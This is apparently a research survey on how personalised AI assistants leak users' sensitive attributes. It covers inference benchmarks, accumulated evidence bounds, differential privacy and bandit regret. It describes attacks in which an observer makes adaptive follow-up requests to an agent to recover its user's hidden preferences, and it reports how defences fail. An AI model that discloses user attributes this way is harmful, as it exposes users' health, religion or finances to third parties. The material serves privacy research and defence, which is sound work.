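An assistant can also state something that its user never told it. For *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 288 histories in which several sessions together reveal a sensitive fact but no single session does. In one, the sessions show that the user is repaying rent arrears through a neighbourhood centre, and the assistant's later task is only to ask a letting office to change a payment date. Yang and colleagues tried six memory systems with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and told it not to volunteer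 private facts. It stated the whole sensitive fact in 5.9 to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. Here the assistant itself infers the fact from several sessions, so checking each stored session for sensitive statements would not prevent the leak.

### Testing what a reply implies

A reply that never states a fact can still let the reader work it out. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, measured how often this happens when an assistant answers routine messages. They invented ten users, each with 27 ordinary memories about things like work, hobbies, diet and appointments. To these they added three records that point to one of ten sensitive attributes:

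- type 1 diabetes, hypertension, pregnancy, insomnia, irritable bowel syndrome or gout
- Judaism or Islam
- financial distress or low income

The assistant then answered one of ten messages about lodging, transport, meals or a work schedule. Leaving out implausible combinations, such as pregnant men, gave 950 cases. For comparison, the assistant answered each message with a control memory, which lacked the three sensitive records.

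To decide whether a task needed the sensitive records, three models separately read each memory and extracted any explicit restriction on the user's plans, such as being unavailable on a certain morning. They found restrictions in 66 of the 300 memories. The same models then judged whether a reply to each message had to mention each restriction. They agreed on 94.5% of the 660 combinations, and the researchers settled the other 36 by hand. A task counted as not needing an attribute if the reply could leave out every restriction in that attribute's records. The leakage scores cover only the 98 of 100 pairs of attribute and task that met this condition.

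Each assistant wrote five replies per case. Huang and colleagues counted a direct disclosure if any of the five contained a name for the attribute, such as "diabetic" or "T1D". To measure inference, they had another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read each reply and give up to three guesses about the sender, without a list of options. The score is the percentage of cases in which Luna named the attribute from at least one of the five replies, minus the same percentage for the control memory. This subtraction removes the effect of lucky guesses and of clues that come from the user's other memories.

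Both versions of the assistant's instructions required it to accommodate the user's relevant needs. The privacy version also required it not to overshare and to include only the personal details the recipient needed.

| Model | Privacy instruction | Attribute named in a reply | Inferred on first guess | Inferred within three guesses | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | 10.3% | 35.8% | 40.8% | 95.1% |
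| GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 0.0% | 21.0% | 25.2% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No | 5.1% | 23.5% | 26.1% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 0.9% | 14.6% | 16.2% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | No | 3.7% | 16.6% | 19.4% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Yes | 0.0% | 13.0% | 16.3% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | No | 34.0% | 53.7% | 55.7% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Yes | 2.9% | 23.9% | 27.4% | 96.2% |
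| Muse Spark 1.3 | No | 55.2% | 59.7% | 61.3% | 97.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Yes | 14.7% | 33.4% | 37.4% | 94.8% |

With the privacy instruction, GPT, Claude and Gemini named the attribute in fewer than 1% of cases, but the reader could still infer it in 16.2% to 25.2%. Naming and inference overlap, since a reader can infer diabetes from a reply that mentions it. Most of Muse Spark's leakage without the privacy instruction came from replies that named the attribute.

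The privacy instruction reduced inferred leakage for every model, by about half for DeepSeek but only from 19.4% to 16.3% for Gemini. More reasoning reduced it much less. Without the instruction, raising GPT-6.1 Sol's reasoning effort from low to high cut direct disclosure from 18.1% to 4.9%, but first-guess inference fell only from 42.2% to 35.4%. With the instruction, direct disclosure was zero at every level of effort, and inference stayed between 21.0% and 24.8%.

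### Help that gives the user away

Many of the leaks came from assistants trying to be helpful. An assistant would read a medical or financial record, work out what someone in that situation might want, and ask the recipient for it, although the task didn't require this. The recipient could then infer the situation from the request.

For users with hypertension, assistants asked for dishes with less salt. For users with insomnia, they requested a quiet room with blackout curtains, away from the lifts. They told organisers that a pregnant user would like an aisle seat and fully cooked food, or that a Jewish user had to be back before sundown on Friday. For a user with a low income, an assistant might accept a longer journey because it fit the user's budget.

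In one case, a coordinator invited a user called Paula to a conference and asked whether to flag any special accommodations for the hotel. The assistant's memory of Paula included a tax record and a clinic note that named type 1 diabetes, and a day of text messages about glucose readings and insulin. Without the privacy instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol asked for "a refrigerator suitable for storing insulin", and the reader's first guess was diabetes. With the control memory, the reader's only guess from any of the five replies was that Paula was vegetarian.

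Deleting the diagnosis from memory would not have solved the problem. Huang and colleagues removed the attribute's name from the records but kept the other details, such as the insulin and glucose monitors. With the privacy instruction, the first-guess score for GPT-6.1 Sol hardly changed, from 21.0% to 20.6%. It was lower, at 14.0%, when the memory stated only that the user had the attribute. Detailed records may leak more because they suggest more things for the assistant to request.

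GPT and Claude also tended to leak the same attributes in the same tasks. Across the 98 pairs, their scores without the privacy instruction had a correlation of 0.71. This suggests that much of the leakage comes from the situations and from a shared tendency to accommodate users, and less from traits specific to one model.

### How the scores depend on the measure

The gap between direct and inferred leakage depends partly on how direct disclosure is defined. Most people would conclude from the request for insulin storage that Paula has diabetes, but "insulin" isn't on the list of words that count as direct disclosure. The list for Judaism contains only "Jewish", "Judaism" and "Jew", so "keep kosher" and "observe Shabbat" don't count either. With longer lists, some of the inferred leakage would count as direct, but recipients would learn just as much.

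InferPriv counts a need as necessary only if a memory lists it as an explicit restriction. None of Paula's records lists a need for a fridge, so the benchmark treats the whole request as unnecessary. But the coordinator had asked about accommodations, so by the standard of the earlier hotel example, Paula's assistant should have requested a fridge without mentioning the insulin.

The completion scores have the same limitation. They measure whether a reply deals with explicit restrictions, such as Paula's meeting on Friday, and would be just as high if the reply left her with nowhere to keep her insulin. Completion fell by no more than 2.3 percentage points with the privacy instruction, but users may have lost help that the benchmark doesn't count. The models that completed the most tasks also tended to leak the most. With only five models this is weak evidence, but the pattern would make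 sense if some models mention more of what they remember, whether or not the recipient needs it.

The leakage score is a form of distinguishing advantage. An observer who sees all five replies must decide whether the sensitive records were in the assistant's memory. If the observer answers yes whenever GPT-5.6 Luna names the attribute, their advantage equals the score. For GPT-6.1 Sol with the privacy instruction and three guesses, the score is 0.25, so the observer would be right about 63% of the time instead of 50%. A different strategy could give the observer a larger advantage.

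Huang and colleagues count the worst of five replies because nobody can take back a disclosure, but a recipient normally gets only one. If we ignore the control correction, the rate for a single reply could be anywhere from a fifth of the published figure, if only one of the five replies reveals the attribute each time, to the full figure, if all five do. For GPT-6.1 Sol, that range is 5% to 25%. The five replies are also attempts at the same message, whereas Li and colleagues' attack combines answers to many separate requests.

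The results also depend on the reader, here GPT-5.6 Luna prompted to act as an adversary looking for private attributes. A hotel coordinator with dozens of bookings probably wouldn't read a reply that closely, but a company could run a similar model on all its messages.

In other ways this reader was weaker than a real recipient. The paper's formal definition gives it both the message and the reply, but the procedure in the appendix shows it only the reply. A real recipient knows what they asked, and may know the user. Someone could also train a reader on a particular assistant's style. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) reports doing this for Claude Opus 4.6. The trained reader could tell which memories the assistant had been using with an advantage of 0.319, compared with 0.058 for an untrained model that looked for stated facts. The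 test covered only one invented user, but an untrained reader may well miss some of what a reply reveals.

### Privacy from the user's point of view

*LUNAR* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, August 2026), another benchmark, seems more encouraging about combining personalisation with privacy. It contains twelve weeks of app records for each of 150 synthetic users, covering clothing, food, housing and travel. Nineteen models answered 300 questions from these users, and GPT-5.1 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for personalisation and, separately, for privacy.

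Models that personalised less tended to get better privacy scores, but six models scored above 3 for both personalisation and privacy. Another four scored above 3 for personalisation and below 3 for privacy. Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Flash personalised about equally well, with scores of 3.83 and 3.90, but only Kimi scored above 3 for privacy.

LUNAR's privacy score is based on whether the judge thought an answer would make the user feel profiled, watched or lectured. It does not measure what other people can learn, because the answers go to the user, who already knows the facts in them. The judge's instructions class "Your budget appears limited" as a severe offence, while using the same information to suggest a cheaper hotel would normally be fine.

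An assistant could do well on LUNAR and badly on InferPriv. If it recommends low-salt dishes to a user with hypertension without discussing the illness, the user has little reason to feel watched. If it asks a restaurant for low-salt dishes, the restaurant may infer the illness. Six models succeeded on LUNAR, so an assistant can use personal data without making its user uncomfortable, at least in the judge's opinion. Human annotators agreed with the judge's privacy scores 71.1% of the time on a sample of 40 answers.

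InferPriv and LUNAR tested different versions of the models, so their results are hard to compare directly. Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked the least of the five models in InferPriv when there was no privacy instruction, whereas the older Gemini 3 Flash was among the models with poor privacy scores in LUNAR. A model that reminds its user of what it knows may still be careful in messages to other people.

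### Asking the user first

Huang and colleagues suggest that when a reply might reveal something sensitive, the assistant should explain the risk and ask for approval before sending it. Showing the user a draft without the explanation would probably not be enough, because the user may not notice what it reveals. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 people in the United States which of eight attributes a model could infer from short texts. Participants recognised the right attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers.

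The participants then learned which attribute the text revealed and tried to rewrite the text to hide that attribute. They succeeded in 28% of cases, compared with 50% for ChatGPT. Most reworded the text, which often left the revealing detail in place, but making the detail more general worked better. The texts were synthetic comments rather than the participants' own messages, so people might be better at spotting clues about themselves.

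Even a plain request for a fridge would hint at Paula's diabetes, as in the hotel example. The assistant could avoid making the request by checking the hotel's public room description. It could also leave some arrangements to the user. For example, a pregnant guest can order a soft drink at dinner without her assistant telling the organiser a week earlier, although the people at her table may still notice.

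How much users object depends on the inference and on who reads it. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from their own conversations. The users were more often curious than distressed. They were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the inferences than with the assistant's provider doing so.

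InferPriv counts every inference by a recipient as a privacy violation. One of its tasks involves a dinner with friends, who may already know that the user is pregnant and want to choose a restaurant that suits her. But if a message to a colleague hinted at the pregnancy, her employer could find out before she is ready to share the news.

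## How repeated observation adds up

One message that hints at a pregnancy may leave a colleague unsure, but the colleague will probably get more messages, just as a restaurant gets more orders and a hotel more bookings. If the user's preferences stay the same, every action is further evidence of them, so an agent that reveals little each time can eventually reveal nearly everything.

Suppose a café sells one lunch with meat and one without, and half of its customers prefer each. A customer's assistant orders the preferred lunch 70% of the time and the other one 30% of the time, choosing afresh each day. After one order, the café's best guess about the customer's preference is right 70% of the time. An order for the vegetarian lunch multiplies the odds that the customer prefers it by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and an order for the meat lunch divides them by the same amount. Two conflicting orders cancel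 out, so the café only has to count which lunch is ordered more often.

After eleven orders, this count gives the right answer whenever at least six of them matched the customer's preference:

Σ (from k = 6 to 11) C(11,k) · 0.7ᵏ · 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.92

The café now guesses the customer's preference correctly 92% of the time, and its information about that preference has risen from 0.12 bits to 0.71, out of a possible 1. The customer has gained nothing, because each lunch is still the preferred one only 70% of the time. The restaurant's accuracy equalled the user's benefit for a single dinner order, but over many orders accuracy can far exceed the benefit.

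Weaker leaks take longer to add up. If the assistant ordered the preferred lunch only 55% of the time, the café would need about 160 orders to be right 90% of the time, compared with nine orders at 70%. As a rule, halving the observer's advantage per action roughly quadruples the number of actions needed. Even so, someone who buys lunch every working day places 160 orders in under eight months.

All of this requires the café to know that the orders come from the same customer. A loyalty card or a long-lived pseudonym links them as well as a name would.

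### A bound on how fast evidence can grow

He and colleagues give a limit that applies to any observer, however clever. It uses the squared Hellinger distance, h², which measures how little two probability distributions overlap. If p₀(v) and p₁(v) are the probabilities of a view v under two possible private facts, then

h² = 1 − Σ √(p₀(v) · p₁(v))

The sum is the overlap. It is 1 when the two facts lead to identical views and 0 when no view could come from both. After n independent sessions, the total variation distance between everything the observer would see under one fact and under the other satisfies

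TV ≤ √(2nh²)

The proof uses the fact that overlaps multiply across independent sessions. One session has an overlap of 1 − h², so n sessions have an overlap of (1 − h²)ⁿ. Total variation is at most √(1 − overlap²), which gives a sharper limit of √(1 − (1 − h²)²ⁿ). The simpler formula follows because (1 − h²)²ⁿ is at least 1 − 2nh².

For the café, h² is 0.083. An observer guesses correctly with probability at most ½(1 + TV), so both limits give a maximum accuracy.

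| Orders seen | Café's actual accuracy | Limit from √(2nh²) | Sharper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 95.7% | 88.1% |
| 11 | 92.2% | none | 96.2% |
| 25 | 98.3% | none | 99.7% |

The simple formula rules nothing out from the sixth order onwards, so it is little use for an agent that leaks as much as this one. It is more useful when each session leaks very little. With an h² of 0.0001, for example, an observer could be right at most 57% of the time after a hundred sessions. By the same formula, the observer's advantage can grow no faster than the square root of the number of sessions. In He and colleagues' test of an agent trained to hide private facts, it grew more slowly than that over eight sessions.

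### When sessions depend on each other

The bound assumes that, once the private fact is fixed, what the observer sees in one session doesn't depend on what happened in the others. Real agents have memories, so this assumption is often false.

Dependence between observations sometimes protects the user. If the café assistant makes mistakes because 30% of its users' records contain the wrong preference, it repeats the same mistake for those users every day. The café then learns nothing new from a second order, and its confidence stays at 70% however many orders it sees. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect for random noise. Repeated queries weaken the protection if the noise is redrawn each time, but not if it is drawn once and reused.

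Dependence between observations can also make them reveal much more together. In the retrieval scheme where a phone sends a list of recipes to each of two servers, each list on its own looks like a series of coin tosses whichever recipe the user wants, so its h² is 0. But the two lists differ only in the recipe the user wants, so anyone who sees both can identify it. The formula for independent sessions would wrongly imply that the two lists together reveal nothing.

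Observers may also choose each request after seeing the last reply. The bound still holds if the replies are otherwise independent, but h² must then be the value for the most revealing request they could make, which may be far higher than the value for a typical request.

### An early case: watching recommendations change

Evidence can accumulate even when the observer never sees the user's actions. Many websites publish lists of related items, such as "customers who bought this item also bought", based on the behaviour of all their users. Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues showed in *You Might Also Like* (2011) that changes in these lists can reveal what one person has done.

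The attacker already knows some of the items in a person's history, perhaps from public reviews. *You Might Also Like*, a Freedom to Tinker summary for general readers, gives the example of a Mozart fan who listens to a Justin Bieber song, which slightly increases the similarity the system calculates between the two artists. One such change reveals little about one person, because each update combines the actions of hundreds or thousands of people. But if the same new item rises in the similar-item lists of several things the person is known to like, that suggests the person has just added it to their history.

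On the book site LibraryThing, this method could make six inferences per user with 90% accuracy, or 58 with 50% accuracy. On Hunch, a recommendation site that published more detailed statistics, it inferred a third of the test users' secret answers without error when tuned for accuracy. Calandrino and colleagues also built a recommender similar to Amazon's and ran it on film ratings from Netflix. In that test, the method inferred 4.5% of the transactions of sufficiently active users with 90% accuracy.

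The tests on real sites involved few users, and the attack missed most transactions and needed some prior knowledge of each person. But it required no fake accounts or access to anyone's records. It worked best on unpopular items and on people with unusual patterns of behaviour, because fewer actions by other people obscured the target's.

### Choosing the next request

A personalised agent's behaviour reveals a user's preferences much more clearly than a list that blends data from thousands of customers. Li and colleagues' attack on hidden user models scored 0.619, compared with 0.100 for the best earlier method. They tested how much of the improvement came from seeing more replies and how much from choosing the requests well.

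If an agent suggests vegetarian restaurants unprompted, its user may be vegetarian, or the best restaurants nearby may happen to be vegetarian. A request about something else, such as catering, could show which explanation is right, so the attacker looks for requests where the agent's choice would differ depending on which of the remaining explanations is true.

Li and colleagues compared an attacker that adapted its requests to earlier replies with one that used a fixed series, on a sample of 3,072 cases. Both made about 15 follow-up requests, but the adaptive attacker scored 0.651 and the fixed one scored 0.281. The number of interactions is therefore a poor guide to how much an observer has learnt, at least when the observer can ask the questions, which a restaurant that only receives orders cannot do.

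Recovering facts about a user is also easier than predicting what the agent will do for them. When Li and colleagues used the recovered facts to predict the agent's behaviour on new tasks, they scored only 0.289, though that was about twice the best earlier result of 0.147.

The tests on memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0 covered 20 facts per service. One rival method found nearly as many of these facts as Li and colleagues' method, but only 11% of its claims were correct, compared with 50% of theirs. The advantage was clear on Amazon's and Mem0's services, but the margins of error overlapped on Google's. The scoring was strict. Each case had one target fact, and any other claim counted as wrong even if it was true of the user.

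Some leaks appeared immediately. Li and colleagues also gave synthetic histories to OpenClaw, a complete personal assistant, and found that it had kept only 28 of the 206 facts they checked. They tested 25 of those 28, and in every case the assistant's first reply contained a choice that matched the fact. The facts OpenClaw hadn't kept were protected, but the assistant also couldn't use them to help anyone.

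### Defending against a patient observer

Li and colleagues then tested three defences against an attacker who could make up to 16 follow-up requests. PrivacyChecker has the agent consider whether each piece of information is appropriate to share, and the attacker still recovered about 65% as much as from an undefended agent. Another defence has the agent reason about what the requester might do with a reply, and the attacker recovered about 90% as much. In both, the agent judges replies one at a time, so it can approve a series of harmless-looking answers that together reveal the user's preference.

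The third defence compares the agent's choices with those the agent would have made without any personal information. It adds up the differences and withholds further personalised choices once the total passes a threshold. This reduced the average recovery score to 0.187, from about 0.49 with no defence.

It also made the agent less useful. When Li and colleagues loosened the threshold, task scores rose on all four benchmarks and recovery rose on three of them. No setting both stopped recovery and kept the undefended agent's performance.

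Some conflict between privacy and task performance was unavoidable in this test. The tasks largely rewarded answers that reflected the user's stored information, and the attacker received those answers, so the lower bound on what a useful action reveals applied to what the attacker saw. But at least one of the defences reduced task performance more than necessary. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, PrivacyChecker allowed a recovery of 0.034 and scored 0.095 on the tasks, while the threshold method allowed 0.037 and scored 0.288. PrivacyChecker therefore did only a third as well on the tasks for almost no extra privacy.

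Surprisingly, keeping a running total contributed almost nothing. Without it, the average recovery score in a smaller test rose only from 0.179 to 0.190. Removing the comparison with an unpersonalised agent raised the score to 0.242 and lowered task performance on every benchmark. Identifying the choices that personalisation had changed therefore mattered much more than keeping the total. These results suggest that tracking accumulated leakage well is still an unsolved problem.

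### How memory draws out more disclosure

In the café example, the assistant's knowledge of its user is fixed, but an assistant that remembers people also changes what they later tell it. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* measured this effect with 300 simulated users. Each was based on one respondent to a US Census Bureau survey and had 24 attributes, such as age, income and health insurance.

Each user had 80 conversations with a support agent, in two versions with the same opening requests. The agent could consult summaries of earlier conversations in only one version. Both versions saved the summaries, and a model then tried to infer the user's attributes from them.

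Across four support models, the model inferred an average of 59.3% of the attributes correctly when the agent had consulted its memory and 53.3% when it hadn't. The conversations were already revealing without memory, though some of the correct answers in both cases would have been easy guesses from population averages. The gap generally widened as the conversations continued. Early on, memory sometimes reduced leakage, because users had less to explain and the conversations were shorter.

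The extra disclosures came from how users responded to what the agent remembered. Users' opening messages stated an attribute about equally often with and without memory, but later messages did so 18.5% of the time with memory and 12.1% without. In more than a third of its replies with memory, the agent brought up something from an earlier session, often by taking it for granted. Users confirmed it or let it stand, and the next summary recorded it again.

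The researchers tested whether this process reinforces itself by removing every mention of certain attributes from the agent's replies for ten sessions. Disclosure of those attributes fell 2.3 times as much as predicted from the effect of each mention on the user's next message. The mentions had also been making later mentions more likely.

Users couldn't avoid this by refusing to answer. In a version where users avoided stating their attributes, those without health insurance declined to discuss it more often than insured users did. After a refusal, the model's next guess shifted towards "not insured", which exposed some users and wrongly labelled others as uninsured.

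A pilot with eight people gave results consistent with this. They discussed their own affairs over 30 sessions and were told not to state any of eight basic attributes, while the agent's access to memory was switched on or off every five sessions. For all eight people, the model made more of its first correct guesses about these attributes in sessions with memory than in sessions without. For seven of them, it correctly inferred at least one attribute that they did not recall stating. Eight people are too few to show how large the effect is, and the main results depend on how realistically a language model simulates a user.

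When the researchers told the agent not to state, assume or ask about personal attributes unless the user raised them, leakage fell to about the same level as without memory. The replies were just as helpful, and most of the improvement in continuity between sessions remained.

The study measured what someone who obtained the record could learn, not what a shop or restaurant could see. But an agent with a fuller record has more to act on, so each later action may reveal more than the earlier ones. A bound that uses the same h² for every session would not account for any such increase.

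### What stays hidden however long anyone watches

No amount of observation can distinguish two users whose agents would always act the same way. Researchers have studied this limit closely in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out what someone wants from what they do. They represent preferences as a reward function, which gives each outcome a numerical value. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the statistical reason, which is that if two reward functions produce data with the same distribution, no method that uses only those data can tell them apart.

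Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Someone who values four dinners at 1, 2, 3 and 4 makes the same choices as someone who values them at 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. An observer can never find out which set of numbers is right, but both sets express the same preferences on different scales. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) likewise treats ambiguity that cannot affect behaviour in any task as inconsequential.

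Other ambiguities last only until the situation changes. One customer may avoid pork for religious reasons and another because of the taste. Their lunch orders could be identical for years, until the café adds a dessert made with pork gelatine. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an observer who can freely design the situations needs only a small number of them to remove all ambiguity of this kind, except for someone who is indifferent to everything. Their proof assumes that the person always acts optimally and that the observer sees what they would do at every point. A café with a fixed menu has little freedom to design situations, but a website that can rearrange its options for each visitor has more.

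A private fact can stay hidden in the same way a preference can. In the hotel example, a guest whose assistant requests a fridge without giving a reason has a one-third chance of having diabetes. If guests with diabetes and guests with other reasons keep making the same requests, the hotel's estimate is still one third after a hundred stays.

However, needs that look identical today may diverge over time. Children grow out of baby milk, while people with type 1 diabetes go on needing insulin. Suppose that five years later all ten guests with diabetes still need a fridge, but only two of the 20 others do. A guest who still requests one then has a 10/12, or 83%, chance of having diabetes. To protect the diagnosis, the assistant's requests for both groups would have to look alike over all five years.

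Long observation can also make an observer confident of something false. Skalse and Abate point out that anyone who infers preferences from behaviour must assume some relationship between the two, and that for human behaviour this assumption will always be partly wrong. When an agent acts for the user, the observer learns most directly about the agent's model of the user. If an assistant has concluded that its user is vegetarian because they once ordered a meal for a vegetarian friend, a hundred vegetarian lunches will convince the café of it too. Further orders will repeat the mistake unless the user corrects the assistant.

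## Adding randomness to actions and what it costs

The assistant that bought lunch at the café got the order wrong 30% of the time. Without those mistakes, a single order would have revealed the customer's preference with certainty. An agent can also make mistakes deliberately, by sometimes choosing at random, so that no single action proves what its user wants. Differential privacy is the standard way to work out how much randomness a given level of protection requires.

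### What differential privacy guarantees

Researchers developed differential privacy for statistics about many people, such as a count of the patients in a hospital with each disease. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set E of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) in E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in E]

The smaller ε is, the less one record can affect the output, and at ε = 0 it has no effect. A looser version adds a small number δ to the right-hand side. A procedure that published someone's whole record with probability δ, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy this version, so δ has to be tiny.

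Normally the organisation that holds everyone's data adds the noise. In local differential privacy, each person's own device adds it before the data leave, so the guarantee also holds against whoever collects them. Applied to an agent's actions, the local form compares two preferences that the same user might have. For any preferences θ and θ′ and any action a,

Pr(a | θ) ≤ e^ε · Pr(a | θ′)

By Bayes' rule, an action then cannot change an observer's odds between any two preferences by more than a factor of e^ε. If the observer initially thought two preferences equally likely, seeing an action with ε = 1 can make the observer at most 73% sure of one of them. This limit applies to every possible action, whereas mutual information is an average.

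The dinner assistant with the patchy memory was seven times as likely to order a given dish for someone the dish suited as for anyone else, so its ε is ln 7, or about 1.9. An assistant that always orders the right dish has no finite ε.

### The best that a private choice can do

Suppose there are K equally likely preferences, each with its own best action, and the agent takes the right action with average probability p. Privacy limits how often it can take the vegetarian's best action for a vegetarian, which is at most e^ε times as often as it takes that action for a user with any one of the other K − 1 preferences. Adding up these inequalities for all K preferences and dividing by K gives

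(K − 1) · p ≤ e^ε · (1 − p)

The left side counts each right action K − 1 times, once for every comparison. The right side counts the occasions when an action goes to someone it doesn't suit, and these cannot exceed the agent's mistakes. Rearranging gives the limit:

p ≤ e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

An agent can reach this limit with randomised response, a method from the 1960s for asking sensitive survey questions. The respondent privately tosses a weighted coin, answers truthfully on heads and picks a random answer on tails. *Randomized algorithms for precise measurement of differentially-private, personalized recommendations* (Laro, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the version for choosing among many items, which picks the best one with exactly the probability given by the formula above.

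| Number of preferences, K | Best accuracy at ε = 1 | Best accuracy at ε = 3 | Best accuracy at ε = 5 | ε needed for 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 95% | 99% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 48% | 87% | 98% | 3.3 |
| 100 | 2.7% | 17% | 60% | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2.0% | 13% | 9.1 |

An ε of 9.1 gives very little protection, because a single action can multiply the odds of a correct guess by about 9,000. A restaurant that started with one chance in 1,000 of guessing the preference could be 90% sure after one order.

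The limit is less severe when each user likes many of the options. If 100 of 1,000 dishes suit each user, an assistant with ε = 1 can make each suitable dish e times as likely to be chosen as an unsuitable one. It then orders a suitable dish 23% of the time, compared with 10% if it chose uniformly at random.

The limit is more severe when most people want the same thing. In the earlier example, one user in ten dislikes coriander, so ordering it for everyone is right 90% of the time. Leaving it out improves the average only if the person who receives the order is more likely than not to dislike coriander. The odds of that start at nine to one against, so privacy rules it out unless e^ε is more than 9, or ε is above about 2.2. Below that, no private assistant can do better on average than one that orders coriander for everyone. Randomised response with ε = 1 would do worse, since it is right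 only 73% of the time.

### Learning from a stream of users

Many agents also learn from one user how to serve the next. Suppose an online shop's agent suggests one product to each visitor and finds out only whether the visitor buys it. The agent can use some information about the visitor, such as past purchases, called the context. This is a contextual bandit problem. The agent's regret is the total reward it loses by not choosing the best product for each visitor. As the agent learns, its average loss per visitor shrinks towards zero if regret grows more slowly than the number of visitors, n, but not if regret grows in proportion to n.

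In *Differentially Private Contextual Linear Bandits*, Shariff and Sheffet (2018) proved that regret must grow in proportion to the number of users, n, if every action has to hide the context of the user it serves. Their result covers any ε below ln 2 (about 0.69) and any δ below 0.25. The proof uses two products and two types of visitor with opposite tastes, where the right product earns 1 point and the wrong one loses 1. If two streams of visitors differ only in one person's type, the privacy guarantee forces the agent to treat that person in nearly the same way in both, although the right products are opposite. If a coin toss decides each visitor's type, the agent loses at least a quarter of a point per visitor on average. More experience doesn't help, because the guarantee restricts the agent's actions even after it has learned what each type of visitor likes.

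The formula for K = 2 extends this to any fixed ε when δ is zero. The agent is wrong at least 1/(1 + e^ε) of the time, which means a loss of 0.54 points per visitor at ε = 1 but only 0.013 at ε = 5. Linear regret therefore means the loss is permanent, but it can be small if there are few options and the guarantee is loose.

Joint differential privacy avoids the problem by protecting each user only from later users. One user's data may have any effect on what that user sees, but can change the probabilities of what all later users see by a factor of at most e^ε, plus δ. Even if the later users compared everything the agent had shown them, they would learn little about the earlier one.

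Shariff and Sheffet's algorithm uses the current visitor's context without noise and adds noise only to its records of earlier visitors. It keeps these records as a tree of partial sums. Any running total combines only about log₂ n of these sums, and each visitor's data enter only about log₂ n of them, so moderate noise in each sum is enough to protect everyone. Apart from logarithmic factors, the main term of the regret is

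√n · d^(3/4) / √ε

where d is the number of features that describe each choice. With a hundred times as many visitors, the average loss is about a tenth as large.

They also proved that privacy increases regret even in a simpler problem with k products and no information about the visitors. Any ε-differentially private agent that learns reasonably well in this problem must have additional regret on the order of k·log(n)/ε. The agent cannot let a few people's reactions determine whether a product is bad, so it must keep trying inferior products for longer.

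Later work has reduced the regret that joint privacy adds. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Private Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits*, found a method whose extra regret from privacy hardly grows with the number of users, and they describe joint privacy as almost free. Attias, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private*, go beyond linear models. Their agent learns from batches of users that double in size and uses each batch only once, so privacy loss does not build up from batch to batch. In some cases, the exact amount of regret that privacy adds is still unknown. For one broad family of models, *Shuffle and Joint Differential Privacy for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) leaves a gap between the best method and the lower bound.

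Learning incurs more regret when users add noise to their data before sending it. *Improved regret bounds in tabular RL under local differential privacy* (2026) proves that, with S kinds of user and a privacy parameter ε of at most 1, regret is at least on the order of √S/ε times what it would be without privacy.

### When someone else sees the action

Joint privacy does not limit what a restaurant learns from a dinner order. Shariff and Sheffet point out that the chosen action reveals the current user's context, which their guarantee allows because only that user sees the action. Attias and colleagues also treat the actions as internal to the system. In one arrangement they describe, the system publishes a general rule and each user applies it privately to their own data. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Differentially Private (Contextual) Bandits Learning*, avoid linear regret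 under local privacy because their guarantee covers the data the server collects, and they also assume the user's device never releases the action.

Laro and colleagues, who work at Apple, object that this assumption often fails in business. A music service has to know exactly which songs it played to pay the musicians, and an advertising platform has to know which adverts it showed. Adding noise to those counts would make the payments wrong. They propose adding noise to the choice of song or advert instead, so that the service can record what it chose without learning much about the preferences behind the choice.

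In a simulation on advertising data, randomised response at ε = 1 led users to click less than they would have on adverts chosen without any personal data, and advertisers and the platform also did worse. Showing everybody the non-personalised adverts would also have given perfect privacy. At ε = 5, randomised response performed almost as well as full personalisation.

A shorter list of candidates also helped. At ε = 5, the chance of choosing the best item rises from 13% with 1,000 candidates to 94% with ten. The server can draw up the shortlist from non-personal information, such as the search term and each item's general popularity. But a list that is too short may leave out the item this user would have liked most, and the simulations gave the best results at an intermediate length. Laro and colleagues conclude that noise alone may not be enough, and suggest also shuffling the reports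 so that the server can't tell whose they are.

### Recommendations that depend on a few friends

Joint privacy reduces an agent's performance only a little when the agent learns from thousands of people, because each person's data have little effect on what it learns. But a recommendation based on someone's friends may depend on only a handful of people. If a site recommends whatever a user's friends have bought, and the user has only one friend, the recommendations reveal that friend's purchases.

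*Personalized Social Recommendations* (Machanavajjhala, Korolova and Das Sarma, 2011) examines how accurate social recommendations can be if they must hide each link in the network. The aim is to prevent the person receiving a recommendation from learning who else is connected to whom, so the results don't show how well an agent can hide its own user's tastes.

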